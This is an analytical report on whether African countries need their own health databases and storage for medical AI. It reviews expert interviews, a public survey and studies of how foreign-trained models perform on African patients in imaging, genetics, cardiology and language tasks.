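# Data sovereignty and local data infrastructure for health AI in Africa

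## The case for African health databases, and who makes it

Data sovereignty is the effective power of a country, or of the people whom data describe, to decide who may hold, see and use the data, and on what terms. In African health policy, calls for data sovereignty usually come with proposals to build data infrastructure. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools for medicine learn from patient records, but most of those records have come from richer countries, and much of Africa's own data passes through servers abroad. Many researchers, officials and health workers therefore conclude that African countries should assemble their own health databases, keep them on the continent and use them to train algorithms that work for African patients. A Kenyan public health researcher, identified in one study only as P056, said, "we need to develop our own databases, our own data storage units". The researcher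 added that once the data are in Africa, people there can use them to develop algorithms that benefit local communities.

### The Nteasee interviews and survey

The remark comes from *Nteasee* (Twi for "to understand"), a 2025 study by Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues. Between October 2023 and January 2024, the team recruited experts through its own contacts, group chats and social media. It chose 50 of the 445 volunteers, across 17 countries: 12 doctors, 12 machine-learning specialists, seven public health researchers and 19 people from other parts of digital health. Each interview lasted roughly 90 minutes to two hours, and the researchers then sorted the transcripts into themes.

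Asiedu and colleagues call investment in local data infrastructure "a common sentiment" among the experts but give no count, so it is unclear how many shared P056's view. Some experts had other priorities. A head of engineering in South Africa wanted researchers to publish more data openly, which is in tension with keeping data local. A Nigerian public health researcher thought Africa has enough data but too little that is clean and structured. A Kenyan community health worker agreed that the data exist, but said they are not in digital form.

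Distrust of foreign technology recurred in the interviews. One Kenyan doctor feared that former colonisers would bring AI models to mine Kenyans' information. The interviewers had partly invited such answers. They told each expert that, by some accounts, colonial history still burdens African countries, and asked how it affects AI in health. Later they asked whether fixing the shortage of data would mean compromising on "privacy and data sovereignty", so experts who spoke of sovereignty may have been prompted to do so.

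The clinicians were more pragmatic than the themes suggest. The team asked them to imagine an American diagnostic program with three known weaknesses, and most said they would use it cautiously and check it for their own purposes. Nine said they would be most concerned about its poorer results for African Americans, whom most thought similar to their own patients. Four named its need for past health records, which many African clinics keep on paper. The clinicians were generally least worried that the program had been trained on data from a different make of imaging device.

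The public survey ran online for a week in November 2023 and had 672 respondents: 169 in Nigeria, 128 in South Africa and 125 each in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda. They were much more optimistic than the experts. About three quarters said they would be likely to trust a health intervention that used AI, and 98% saw at least some benefit for their country. Yet 66% thought AI would empower rich countries at Africa's expense, 45% saw some connection between AI and colonialism, and 47% were at least moderately concerned about AI in health care.

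Near the end of the survey, each respondent read one of two randomly assigned descriptions of a company that needed more data from people in the respondent's country to improve a medical chatbot. For 335 respondents, the company was HealthMax International, based in the United States. For the other 337, it was HealthMax Afrique, based in their own country. The descriptions were otherwise identical, and both promised to make the information public but warned that the company would keep some ownership rights and might sell the data or pass them to third parties such as health insurers. Respondents said whether they would take part and rated the project from 1 to 5 on four good outcomes and four bad ones.

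The name made little difference. Positive ratings were about 5% higher on average for the local company. Of those who read about the American company, 56% rated privacy concerns high or very high, compared with 46% of those who read about the local one. The two groups did not differ significantly on data colonialism, exploitation and other harms. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a ten-point gap about one time in a hundred. But respondents gave eight ratings, so a gap on one of them is weaker evidence than it would be if they had given only that rating.

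This bears on P056's proposal less directly than it seems to, because the two versions changed the company's name and home country but never mentioned where the data would be stored. The test therefore measures feelings about who collects data. A local owner does seem to ease some worries about privacy, but 46% of people were still highly worried about a company from their own country. Asiedu and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the assumption that the public shares experts' notions of data colonialism. That goes a little far, since two thirds of the public agreed that rich countries stand to gain at Africa's expense, even though they did not judge an American data project more harshly for it. The comparison is also uneven, because the experts talked for up to two hours while the public mostly ticked boxes.

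The survey also sampled a narrow part of the public. It admitted only adults who had finished secondary school, said they could read complex technical English and had already heard of AI. Nearly half were in their twenties, and 58% had a bachelor's degree. Asiedu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A national health database would have to cover patients such as a farmer in northern Ghana who speaks Dagbani and attends a clinic with paper files, but the survey provides no evidence of what such patients think.

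The study ends with a five-part call to action, which includes funding and building local data centres and compute (the processors that AI runs on) because health data are so sensitive. Asiedu and colleagues expect this to address concerns about sovereignty, ownership, security and privacy, and to improve access to representative data. They didn't test any of these effects, and based the recommendation on what experts told them. Google, which rents out cloud storage and computing, paid for the research, and everyone who wrote it works or has worked there and may own its stock. The finding that people scarcely mind a foreign company is therefore convenient for the sponsor, and an independent team should repeat it first. The advice to build locally looks less convenient for Google, but it doesn't specify who should own the data centres, and an American company could build one in Nairobi.

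### Ministers, scientists and sellers of server space

Many others share P056's position. In October 2026 member states of the African Union (AU) validated a framework for governing health data, which the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the AU's public health agency, will finalise. Jean Kaseya, Africa CDC's director-general, says in allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026), "Health sovereignty begins with owning, protecting and using our own data". Under the framework's federated approach, countries would exchange information across borders while each kept oversight of its own system, rather than pooling their data in one continental warehouse. Africa CDC expects the AU to consider the framework in 2027.

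Ministers and executives at a United Nations conference in Tangier in April 2026 defined "sovereign data" more strictly, as data that Africans store, process and govern within the continent, according to Africa Renewal's *Africa pushes for data sovereignty and digital Independence* (2026). South Africa's deputy minister of communications, Mondli Gungubele, made an economic argument, saying that much of the value of African users' data "still flows out of Africa" (Tredger, 2026, *Africa urged to cement digital sovereignty*). In the same week, President Cyril Ramaphosa told executives of Palo Alto Networks, an American cybersecurity company, in Silicon Valley that South Africa wants to benefit from international expertise while building its own capabilities, according to SAnews' *President Ramaphosa emphasises data sovereignty, cybersecurity in AI partnerships* (2026).

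Scientists tend to start their case with the patients. *Themed Challenges to Solve Data Scarcity in Africa* (2025) points to the continent's genetic diversity, the highest in the world, and its more than 3,000 ethnic groups, and says that medical imaging there lacks both representative datasets and secure central storage. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, argues more broadly in the university's *Africa's Artificial Intelligence Future Needs Local Roots* that local data centres would speed up services, bring data under local control, cut the cost of sending data overseas, keep systems running when an undersea cable breaks, and create jobs. In Semafor's *Why we need to domesticate Africa's health algorithm*, Francisca Mutapi, an immunologist at the University of Edinburgh, calls for African countries to "domesticate" health AI.

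Some advocates of local data infrastructure work for companies that sell it. Adil El Youssefi, who told the Tangier meeting that Africa needs ten times its present data-centre capacity, runs Africa Data Centres. Vermaak (2026), who wrote *Sovereign data governance will drive Africa's economic independence and technological innovation*, is chief commercial officer of Digital Parks Africa, another data-centre company. They may well be right about demand, but their companies would lose little if governments rented more space than their hospitals could use.

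### How a patient record becomes training data

A woman with a cough might have a chest X-ray at a clinic in Nairobi. The machine saves the image, and the clinic's software links it to her name, age, test results and radiologist's report. These records serve her own care. To turn the image into training data, somebody has to copy it out of the clinic's system, remove her name and other identifying details, and convert the file to the same format as thousands of others. Somebody also has to label the image, for example as "tuberculosis" or "no tuberculosis", preferably with a label that a laboratory test confirms.

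A program then runs each image through a model, which is a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. The model outputs a probability of tuberculosis, and the program adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference between that probability and the label. This process, called training, is repeated over all the images many times until the errors stop falling. Developers hold some images back to test the model on patients who were not in the training data. When those patients come from the place where doctors will use the model, the test is called local validation.

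Fine-tuning adjusts a model that someone else has trained, using further data, often far less than the original training took. Inference is using the finished model on a new case, such as producing a probability from a new X-ray, without changing the model's parameters. Training a large language model can occupy thousands of graphics chips (GPUs) for weeks, while a small X-ray model can do inference on a laptop in the clinic. United Nations University calls heavy work in large data centres "cloud AI" and processing close to the patient, on a phone or a hospital computer, "edge AI".

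P056 called for databases and storage units, which are separate purchases. Storage means disks. At ten megabytes an image, 100,000 chest X-rays fill one terabyte, which a single ordinary disk can hold. A database is an organised collection of records together with the software that finds, links and updates them. Matching two X-rays of the same woman from different hospitals requires a good database. Compute means the processors, mainly GPUs, that train and run models. A country can have plenty of disks and hardly any compute. A cloud is a stock of disks and processors that a company rents out over the network, and the customer pays for use. These machines are housed in physical buildings in places such as Virginia, Frankfurt or Nairobi.

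### Residency, localisation, ownership and sovereignty

Data residency refers to the country where data are physically stored. If a clinic keeps its X-rays in a Nairobi data centre, on servers owned by an American cloud company, the data reside in Kenya. Data localisation is a legal rule that requires organisations to store or process data, or a copy of them, inside the country. If Kenya had such a rule for X-rays, the clinic would comply with it.

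Ownership is a claim to property. In this case, the company owns the servers, and the clinic may own the files, depending on the law and its contract. The patient may have a right to see her image or to object to some uses of it without owning anything.

Sovereignty depends on who can actually make decisions about the data. The American company runs the machines, installs the updates and sets the prices. It may also be able to read the clinic's files or lock the clinic out of them. How much power it has depends on the contract, who holds the encryption keys and the laws that bind the company at home. An article on CircleID points out that a country can require sensitive data to stay within its borders and still depend on foreign cloud providers, foreign software and outside security services. Conversely, if the clinic stored its X-rays in Frankfurt but only Kenyans held the encryption key,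 Kenyans would still decide who could read them.

The ministers in Tangier used one term for both where data is stored and who controls it. The AU's 2022 Data Policy Framework treats these separately and advises member states against strict localisation rules (IAPP, *AU Data Policy Framework contains 'nuanced views' of data sovereignty, localization*, 2023).

When P056 speaks of "our own data", "our" could mean the Kenyan state, a community or the patients, and their interests can conflict. *Digital Sovereignty in Africa*, a policy brief, describes digital sovereignty as an effort to reaffirm "the authority of state actors over cyberspace". Kaseya similarly commends a framework that puts governments in the lead. On this view, a health ministry would be exercising sovereignty if it gave a research company every X-ray in the country, even if patients objected.

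Sovereignty for a patient would mean that the woman with the cough can find out who uses her image, and refuse. Sovereignty for a community is harder to define, because a dataset can affect a whole group even after every name is removed. If researchers report that a disease gene is common in one ethnic group, members who never gave a sample may be affected. Some of the experts whom Asiedu and colleagues interviewed were thinking more of communities than of ministries. A public health researcher in Zambia complained that large organisations collect data when neither the country nor the community has asked them to, and a policy maker in Malawi wanted communities to know what they may demand. Gyekye, in *The new meaning of digital sovereignty in Africa*, extends the term to include making informed choices about AI and sharing in the value it generates.

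### The argument in seven premises

Few advocates set out the whole case in order. Put together from what they say, it runs as follows.

1. AI trained elsewhere serves African patients worse than it serves the patients it learned from.
2. Training or fine-tuning on African data would correct this.
3. Such data exist, or African health systems can produce them.
4. Storing the data at home gives control over them.
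5. Control brings value, in better tools, in research and in income.
6. The cost is bearable.
7. The data are at least as safe at home as they would be abroad.

Therefore African countries should build their own health databases and the storage to hold them.

The list combines two separate arguments. The claims about foreign AI and local data (1 to 3) concern accuracy. If they are true, they are a reason to use African records in medical AI, but not a reason to store those records in Africa. Engineers in California can train a model on Kenyan X-rays, and engineers in Nairobi can fine-tune an American model on processors they rent in Ireland. The claims about control and value (4 and 5) concern power and money. They would still apply if every foreign model worked perfectly in Kisumu, because a country may object to a foreign company having final control over its citizens' records.

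P056 moves from storage to accuracy in a single sentence, which says that Africans can build algorithms that help once they store the data. Local storage could help, since a Kenyan ministry may open its records to Kenyan researchers more readily than a foreign company would. But that depends on the ministry's access rules, and a national server will not improve diagnosis if researchers cannot use it.

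The claim that storing data at home gives control (4) matters more than its advocates usually acknowledge, because the hope of value (5) depends on it. Evidence from Kenya also casts doubt on the claim. The University of Oxford's *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* describes research on Kenyan projects that set out to strengthen national control but still relied on foreign infrastructure, capital and expertise. The research suggests that these projects could in some cases deepen the dependence they were meant to end.

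Speakers on sovereignty often assume safety (7) without arguing for it. Marwala treats data kept at home as better protected more or less by definition. Africa CDC is less sure of present conditions, and its statement in allAfrica lists gaps in privacy protection, cybersecurity and legal safeguards among the risks to patients' data.

On cost (6), Africa starts with under 2% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026). A server room that a health ministry can afford may still be a poor purchase if the same money would have paid for the nurses, laboratory tests and electricity that a clinic needs to produce usable records.

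## Does AI trained elsewhere fail African patients?

The evidence supports the first two premises, that foreign AI serves African patients worse and that African data would correct this, but only for some medical tasks. Most genetic risk scores built on European data predict almost nothing in Uganda. But doctors in Nigeria found roughly twice as many pregnant women and new mothers with weak hearts when they used algorithms that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, helped develop on data from American patients. Results for medical imaging fall between these two, and researchers have sometimes closed the gap in performance with scans from a few dozen local patients or fewer.

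### How a model goes wrong in a new place

Distribution shift is a difference between the patients, diseases or equipment represented in a model's training data and those found where it is used. A model learns whatever patterns separate the sick from the healthy in its training records. Some of these patterns come from the disease, but others come from a particular scanner, a hospital's habits or the age of its patients, and may not hold elsewhere.

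Equipment is the most visible difference. *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (Akinmuleya, Akano and colleagues, 2026) used Nigerian brain scans from machines of 0.3 to 1.5 tesla. Many hospitals in richer countries have 3-tesla machines, and weaker magnetic fields generally give noisier images. The imaging studies below suggest that the clinicians Asiedu and colleagues interviewed worried too little about such differences.

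Patients and illnesses differ too. According to *Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning for improved Convolutional Baseline for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2024), African brain-tumour patients tend to be scanned late and to have other illnesses, so their scans differ from those in Western datasets. Age can matter as much as nationality. The Mayo Clinic's heart algorithm was trained on patients with an average age of 61, while the Nigerian women on whom researchers later tested it had a median age of 31.

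Language and record-keeping cause other failures. A program that needs five years of blood test results won't work in a clinic that keeps its records on paper cards, and a model that handles English well may misread a patient's message in Dagbani. A model can also get the diagnosis right and still be useless, because it recommends a drug that the pharmacy doesn't stock or a heart scan in a district without a scanner. To avoid this, the model needs information about what the clinic can offer, which training on local patients' images wouldn't provide.

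### The same test at 2% and at 20%

A test can also become less useful with no change in the machine, the images or the biology. Suppose a program reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who have the disease, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of those who don't. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who really have tuberculosis:

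PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If a program flags 90% of people with tuberculosis and 10% of those without it, a smaller share of its flags will be correct where the disease is rarer. In a hospital chest clinic where 20% of patients have tuberculosis, out of 1,000 patients it would flag 180 of the 200 with the disease and 80 of the 800 without it, so 180 of 260 flags, or 69%, would be correct. If a health ministry used the same program to screen a town where 2% of people have tuberculosis, out of 1,000 people it would flag 18 of the 20 with the disease and 98 of the 980 without it, so only 18 of 116 flags, or about 16%, would be correct.

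Users can deal with this without retraining the model by changing the threshold, which is the probability at which the program raises an alarm. If a stricter threshold lowered sensitivity to 70% and raised specificity to 98%, the program would catch 14 of the town's 20 patients and raise about 20 false alarms, for a PPV of 42%. It would miss four more patients than before but spare 78 people a false alarm. The looser threshold is probably better if an alarm leads to a cheap sputum test, and the stricter one if it leads straight to months of drugs.

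The program's probabilities also need adjusting. In the chest clinic the odds of tuberculosis are 200 to 800, or 0.25. In the town they are 20 to 980, or about 0.02, roughly 12 times lower. If the disease looks the same on X-rays in both places, dividing the program's odds by that ratio corrects them for the town. A townsperson to whom the program gives a 50% probability (odds of 1) then has odds of about 0.08, or a 7.5% chance of being ill.

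Both corrections depend on local validation to measure how common the disease is and whether the program's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the new setting. For a rare disease, this requires a large sample. A trial on 1,000 townspeople would include about 20 with tuberculosis, and if the program flagged 18 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 70% to 97%.

A genetic risk score for type 1 diabetes is a real example of a model that needed only a new threshold. Such a score adds up many small genetic differences, each weighted by the strength of its link to the disease. *The impact of ancestry on performance of type 1 diabetes genetic risk* (Squires, Katte and colleagues, 2025) tested a 67-variant score developed from European data on 144 people with type 1 diabetes and 5,001 without it in Uganda and Cameroon. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC),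 the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen person without the disease, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The European score reached an AUC of 0.88, the same as among Americans of European ancestry, and a score developed in people of African ancestry did no better (0.87).

However, people of African ancestry had lower scores overall, whether or not they were ill. In the American part of the study, a threshold of 11.5 identified 91% of type 1 diabetes patients of European ancestry but only 53% of those of African ancestry. Scores in Uganda and Cameroon followed a similar pattern. A clinic in Kampala could therefore use the European score, but the European threshold would miss many of its type 1 diabetes patients.

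### Brain tumours and the BraTS-Africa scans

Before surgery or radiotherapy for a glioma, a common kind of brain tumour, a radiologist outlines the tumour on MRI scans. Programs can also draw these outlines, a task called segmentation. Much of the research uses scans from the Brain Tumor Segmentation Challenge (BraTS), a contest whose main glioma collection has 1,251 training cases, largely from well-equipped hospitals. In 2023 the organisers added BraTS-Africa, with 95 patients from African imaging centres: 60 for training, 15 for validation and 20 for the final test.

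The Dice score is the usual measure of how closely the program's outline matches the radiologist's. It is twice the overlap between the two outlines divided by their combined size, scaled so that 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. In *Bridging the Gap*, Amod, Smith and colleagues (2023) trained one model design on four different sets of scans and tested each version on the 15 African validation patients.

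| Training scans | Average Dice score | Dice score for the whole tumour |
|---|---|---|
| 60 African | 59 | 61 |
| 1,251 from the main collection | 80 | 75 |
| Both sets mixed | 79 | 77 |
| Main collection first, then the 60 African scans | 82 | 91 |

Fine-tuning on African scans gave the best result because the model got better at outlining the whole tumour, including the swelling around it. Swelling is hard to see on low-resolution scans, and the model had to learn what it looks like on them. But the fine-tuned model was worse than the foreign one at outlining the part of the tumour that lights up with contrast dye.

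The foreign model averaged 80 on the African patients, the same as on 219 patients from the main contest. In Africa it scored five points lower on whole tumours and five points higher on the part that takes up dye. With only 15 African patients, these results are all uncertain. Removing one unusual patient raised the fine-tuned model's average by 2.4 points, more than its lead over the foreign model.

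Later work partly supports this. *Training Beyond Convergence* (2026) describes a similar comparison by Zhao and colleagues, in which only the model trained on foreign data and fine-tuned on African data did well, scoring 93 on whole tumours. But in *Brain Tumor Segmentation in Sub-Sahara Africa with Advanced Transformer and ConvNet Methods*, Musah, Amoako-Atta and colleagues (2025) found that adding foreign scans didn't help. Their model scored 81 on 35 African validation patients after training on the 60 African scans alone, and 80 when they added 200 foreign scans.

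Amod and colleagues had reached only 59 with 60 African scans. The two teams used different software and tested on different numbers of patients, so the 22-point difference has no single explanation. The higher score does show that 60 local scans can be enough for a respectable model. Musah and colleagues conclude that models trained on African scans consistently beat those that relied on mixed or foreign data, but in their own results the model trained on mixed data did slightly better on whole tumours (87 against 85).

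The newest comparison found no consistent disadvantage for African patients. *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?* (Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues, 2026) tested four foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data so that others can adapt them. It compared 146 African patients with 150 from the Netherlands. MedSAM2, with no further training, scored 86 on the African scans and 82 on the Dutch ones. On one type of scan, Medical-SAM2 scored lower for the African patients, at 57 against 70. The other two were general-purpose models adapted to the task with about 75 scans from each place. One scored 63 on the African scans and 62 on the Dutch, and the other scored 73 and 78.

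When the team added 625 Dutch scans to the training set, those two models' scores rose to 80 and 82 on the Dutch patients. A model trained from scratch also reached 82. On this evidence, the number of scans mattered more than the continent they came from, and foundation models helped most where scans were scarce, as they are in Africa. MedSAM2's score is higher than it would be in practice, though, because the program needs a user to draw a box around the tumour. The researchers took that box from the radiologists' correct outline, which made it more accurate than one a busy clinician would draw.

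### Dementia scans and the danger of shortcuts

Results for dementia look worse for foreign models but are harder to interpret. Akinmuleya and colleagues had scans from 88 Nigerians, of whom 31 had dementia, 22 had Parkinson's disease and 35 were healthy. They froze the parameters of four foundation models, trained only a small classifier on top of each, and compared them with a model trained from scratch on the Nigerian scans. With the best combination of images, the model trained from scratch classified 53% of people correctly, compared with 40% to 43% for the frozen models. Three of the four frozen models classified almost everyone as having dementia, and doing so for all 75 people with those images would have been correct 41% of the time.

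But the locally trained model may not have learned to recognise disease either. Maps of the image areas that influenced its answers showed a hotspot at one edge for nearly every type of scan, which suggests a shortcut unrelated to the brain. The model could also have relied on age, because the people with dementia averaged 65 years and the healthy ones 34. The study had no comparison group from another continent, so it cannot rule out that the frozen models would have done just as badly on 88 people elsewhere with the same mix of ages and machines. The team also did not try fine-tuning those models.

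Mouheb and colleagues used an easier task, distinguishing people with dementia from healthy people, in groups of 50 Nigerians and 97 Americans. One foundation model reached an AUC of 0.85 on the Nigerians and 0.80 on the Americans, and light fine-tuning added 0.01 to each. They warn that the Nigerian figure may be too high, again because of the age gap between patients and healthy people. A model trained on African data with this flaw could do well in a Nigerian test but fail in clinics there, where most patients who need a diagnosis are old.

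### Fetal ultrasound in five countries

The clearest case for using a small amount of local data comes from *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings* (Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a model on images from 1,792 pregnant women in Spain to recognise whether an ultrasound image shows the fetus's head, abdomen, thigh bone or chest. Such a model could help a midwife with little ultrasound training capture the right views. They tested it on images from 1,008 women in Denmark and 25 in each of Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda.

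The Spanish model's AUC was above 0.95 in Denmark. Its results were generally lower and less consistent in the African centres, except in Algeria, where its AUC was 0.98 even though it had not been trained on any Algerian images. The Algerian clinics used the same brand of machine as the Spanish hospitals and a similar scanning method. This suggests that differences in equipment and technique, more than differences between African and European pregnancies, caused much of the weaker performance at the other African centres.

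The researchers then fine-tuned the last four layers of the model on images from each African centre and compared it with a model trained only on that centre's images. In Malawi, the local-only model scored 0.93 and the fine-tuned one 0.99. The scores were 0.91 and 0.99 in Egypt, and 0.90 and almost 1.00 in Algeria. The gains were small in Uganda and Ghana, where the local-only models already scored at least 0.98. Images from four to six women per centre were enough to bring the fine-tuned model close to its best score. Fine-tuning needed under two gigabytes of graphics memory, which an ordinary gaming computer has.

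These numbers probably overstate the tool's performance somewhat. Half of each African group was set aside for training, which left about a dozen women per country for testing. None of the African sets contained images in the "other" category, so the researchers filled it with Spanish ones, and a model could have learned that African-looking images never belong there. Recognising a fetal head is also much easier than diagnosing a problem with it. Still, the study supports a modest version of P056's claim. Adding African data, little enough to fit on a memory stick, improved the tool, but the best version used Spanish data too.

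### Genetic risk scores, and differences within Africa

Genetics provides the strongest evidence that foreign models fail. To build a genetic risk score, researchers compare the DNA of many thousands of people to find variants that are more common in those with a given disease or trait. Many of these variants have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with a nearby one that does. In another population, the two may not be inherited together, or the variant may be too rare to be useful. *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction*, a 2026 review, reports that European-trained scores lose about 80% of their performance in people of African ancestry in Britain.

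Polygenic scores derived from European data do even worse in Uganda. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* (Majara, Kalungi and colleagues, 2023) used British data from people of European ancestry to predict 32 traits in rural Ugandans. On average, the scores explained 0.7% of the differences between people. The best score, for platelet size, explained 3.6%. *Driving Global Health equity and precision medicine through African genomic data* adds that European-derived scores could not predict prostate cancer in African men.

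Data from people of African ancestry can improve genetic predictions for African patients, but a score that helps in one African population may predict poorly in another. In *Transferability of genetic risk scores in African populations*, Kamiza, Toure and colleagues (2022) used genetic scores to predict levels of LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries. Among 2,598 Zulu people in and around Durban, a score from European data explained 1.6% of the variation and one from African American data explained 8.1%. Among 6,407 people from villages in southern Uganda, the African American score explained only 0.026%, about 300 times less than in Durban. The researchers think that genetic differences between the two groups contributed to this gap, as did differences in age, weight and way of life, since the South Africans lived in a city and the Ugandans in the countryside.

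Majara and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of polygenic scores varies as much between regions of Africa as between continents outside it. *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* (Kamiza, Chikowore and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It combined data from about 26,000 people in eastern, western and southern Africa with data from 81,000 people of African ancestry elsewhere. Scores from genetically similar populations were more accurate than those from genetically distant ones. *APOL1* gene variants that greatly raise the risk of kidney disease in African Americans were rarer in continental Africa and had weaker effects there.

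That finding suggests that data from African Americans are an unreliable guide to Malawians, at least for kidney disease genes. It complicates the view of many clinicians interviewed by Asiedu and colleagues, who thought their patients resembled African Americans.

Genetic differences between African populations also complicate the case for national databases. A genetic score that Nigeria developed from Nigerians might fail in Kenya. Yet one country may have too little data to find anything, as happened in an earlier study of kidney function in Uganda alone. Researchers need to analyse data from many African populations together, and closed national databases would make that harder.

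### An American heart algorithm in Nigeria

Peripartum cardiomyopathy is a weakening of the heart around the end of pregnancy or in the months after birth. Northern Nigeria has the highest reported rate in the world, about one case per 100 live births. Doctors often miss it because many healthy pregnant women have similar symptoms. *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of AI screening in Nigerian teaching hospitals. One group of women was tested with a digital stethoscope and an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and algorithms checked the recordings for signs of a weak heart. The other group received usual care.

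The trial covered 1,232 women. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that doctors found weak hearts in 4.1% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group. A gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. *Contextual challenges in implementing artificial intelligence for healthcare in low-resource environments*, by the trial team, reports one extra case found for every 47 women screened. The result for the standard 12-lead ECG was weaker, at 3.4% against 2.0% according to The Hospitalist, and chance could easily explain the difference. The Mayo Clinic publicises a twelvefold advantage for the stethoscope, but that figure uses a stricter definition of a weak heart.

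The trial is good evidence that foreign AI can help African patients. It doesn't show whether the algorithms work as well in Nigeria as in the United States, or whether a Nigerian model would work better. The available accuracy figures for the two countries are encouraging. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, a 2026 review, lists an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 for the stethoscope in Nigeria and 0.85 in four American health networks, though the two studies defined a weak heart differently. Several members of the trial team have a financial interest in the ECG technology.

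Adedinsewo, Johnson and colleagues (2026) have since tested the ECG algorithm alone in a larger study, *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*. They ran two versions on recordings from 1,820 women in Israel, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States, including 576 Nigerians. Across all four countries, the version that American regulators had cleared for sale reached an AUC of 0.87, but at its preset threshold it caught only 46% of the women with weak hearts. The newer version reached 0.93 and caught 64%.

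The newer version improved without any African training data. Its developers added records from about 346,000 more Mayo Clinic patients, including some 38,000 women aged 18 to 49, and tuned the model further. The older version was trained mostly on people twice the age of a new mother, so the younger American women's records probably account for much of the improvement. The newer version still missed more than a third of cases at a threshold its developers had chosen for a general population. A maternity hospital in Kano that could afford more follow-up heart scans could lower the threshold and find more cases.

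Other foreign tools had already performed well in Africa. *Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare in Africa* (Owoyemi et al., 2020) reported that an AI program for diabetic eye disease had performed acceptably in Zambia, and that CAD4TB, which looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, compared well with human experts in Zambia and Tanzania. The paper also warned that algorithms built outside Africa might be poorly suited to Africans.

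Local origin does not guarantee that a tool works, either. In *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa*, Segun-Omosehin, Omiye and colleagues (2025) list several AI health products available in Kenya, including an app that estimates blood pressure and cholesterol from a video of the user. They found little or no data on whether these products work, and no published validation in Kenya or any other African country.

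### Language models in African clinics

General language models, like those behind ChatGPT, are trained mainly on text in English and a few other widely written languages, and they answer questions about American medicine better than questions about Kenyan medicine. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) measured the gap with *AfriMed-QA*, a set of about 15,000 medical questions from 16 African countries. The 30 models they tested did worse on its multiple-choice questions than on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. General models did better than models specialised for medicine, so extra medical training did not make up for using a weaker model. All of the models tested are now several generations old.

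*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a primary care chain in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a program, running on an OpenAI language model, that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the program. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries, so fewer errors in the notes may not mean healthier patients. OpenAI helped to run the study.

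An American model reduced mistakes in Penda's Kenyan clinics without first being trained on a national database of Kenyan records. Penda's clinicians write their notes electronically and in English, which suits a language model. Supporting a community health worker who speaks Kinyarwanda and keeps a paper register would be a harder test.

### What each kind of task needs

The case for training on African data is strongest for genetic risk scores. Existing scores for cholesterol and kidney function explain almost none of the variation among African patients, so changing the threshold can't fix them, and data from one African population may not work for another. Type 1 diabetes is an exception because a few variants in one region of the genome account for most of the inherited risk, and a score developed from European data already captures it. Researchers should therefore test existing scores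 before paying for new ones.

Models that outline brain tumours or read fetal ultrasound mostly need fine-tuning on local data, especially where hospitals use older or weaker machines. The fine-tuning takes little data, from half a dozen women for ultrasound to several dozen patients for tumours, though experts still have to label every image. A hospital could collect that much itself, and should collect new data and fine-tune again when it buys a new scanner. For dementia, the existing Nigerian scans can't show whether foreign models fail or what would fix them, because there are too few scans and the patients and healthy volunteers differ too much in age.

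The heart algorithm and the tuberculosis X-ray programs need local validation and a threshold set for local patients, and perhaps nothing more. The same is probably true of language models used in English, since a clinic can put the national treatment guidelines and its own drug list into the model's instructions and check the answers against its doctors' judgement. For languages with little written text, local recordings and text may be essential, because instructions can't fix a model that works poorly in the language itself.

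Many foreign AI tools serve African patients worse, but it isn't safe to assume that any particular one does. Local data usually help, and validation always requires them. Outside genetics, the tasks here needed hundreds or thousands of well-labelled records at most, rather than a whole country's. Many clinics would struggle to supply even those, because their records are on paper.

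## From patient records to data that can train a model

About 90% of Zambia's health facilities use a national computer platform to report on disease outbreaks, but only a quarter keep electronic records of individual patients. The figures come from the *Zambia Digital Health Case Study* (2025) by the Global Fund, an international organisation that funds work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. This gap is the main difficulty with the third premise, that usable health data exist in Africa or that its health systems can produce them. Health ministries have plenty of totals, but a diagnostic model needs records of individual patients to learn from. A well-run hospital can probably assemble the few thousand labelled records that most tasks outside genetics need, but a dataset that represents a whole country is much harder to build.

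### From a consultation to a dataset

Suppose the woman with a cough lives in a rural district. A nurse sees her at a health centre, the district hospital X-rays her chest, and a laboratory in the provincial capital tests her sputum. Researchers training a tuberculosis model need X-rays linked to test results for her and thousands of other patients.

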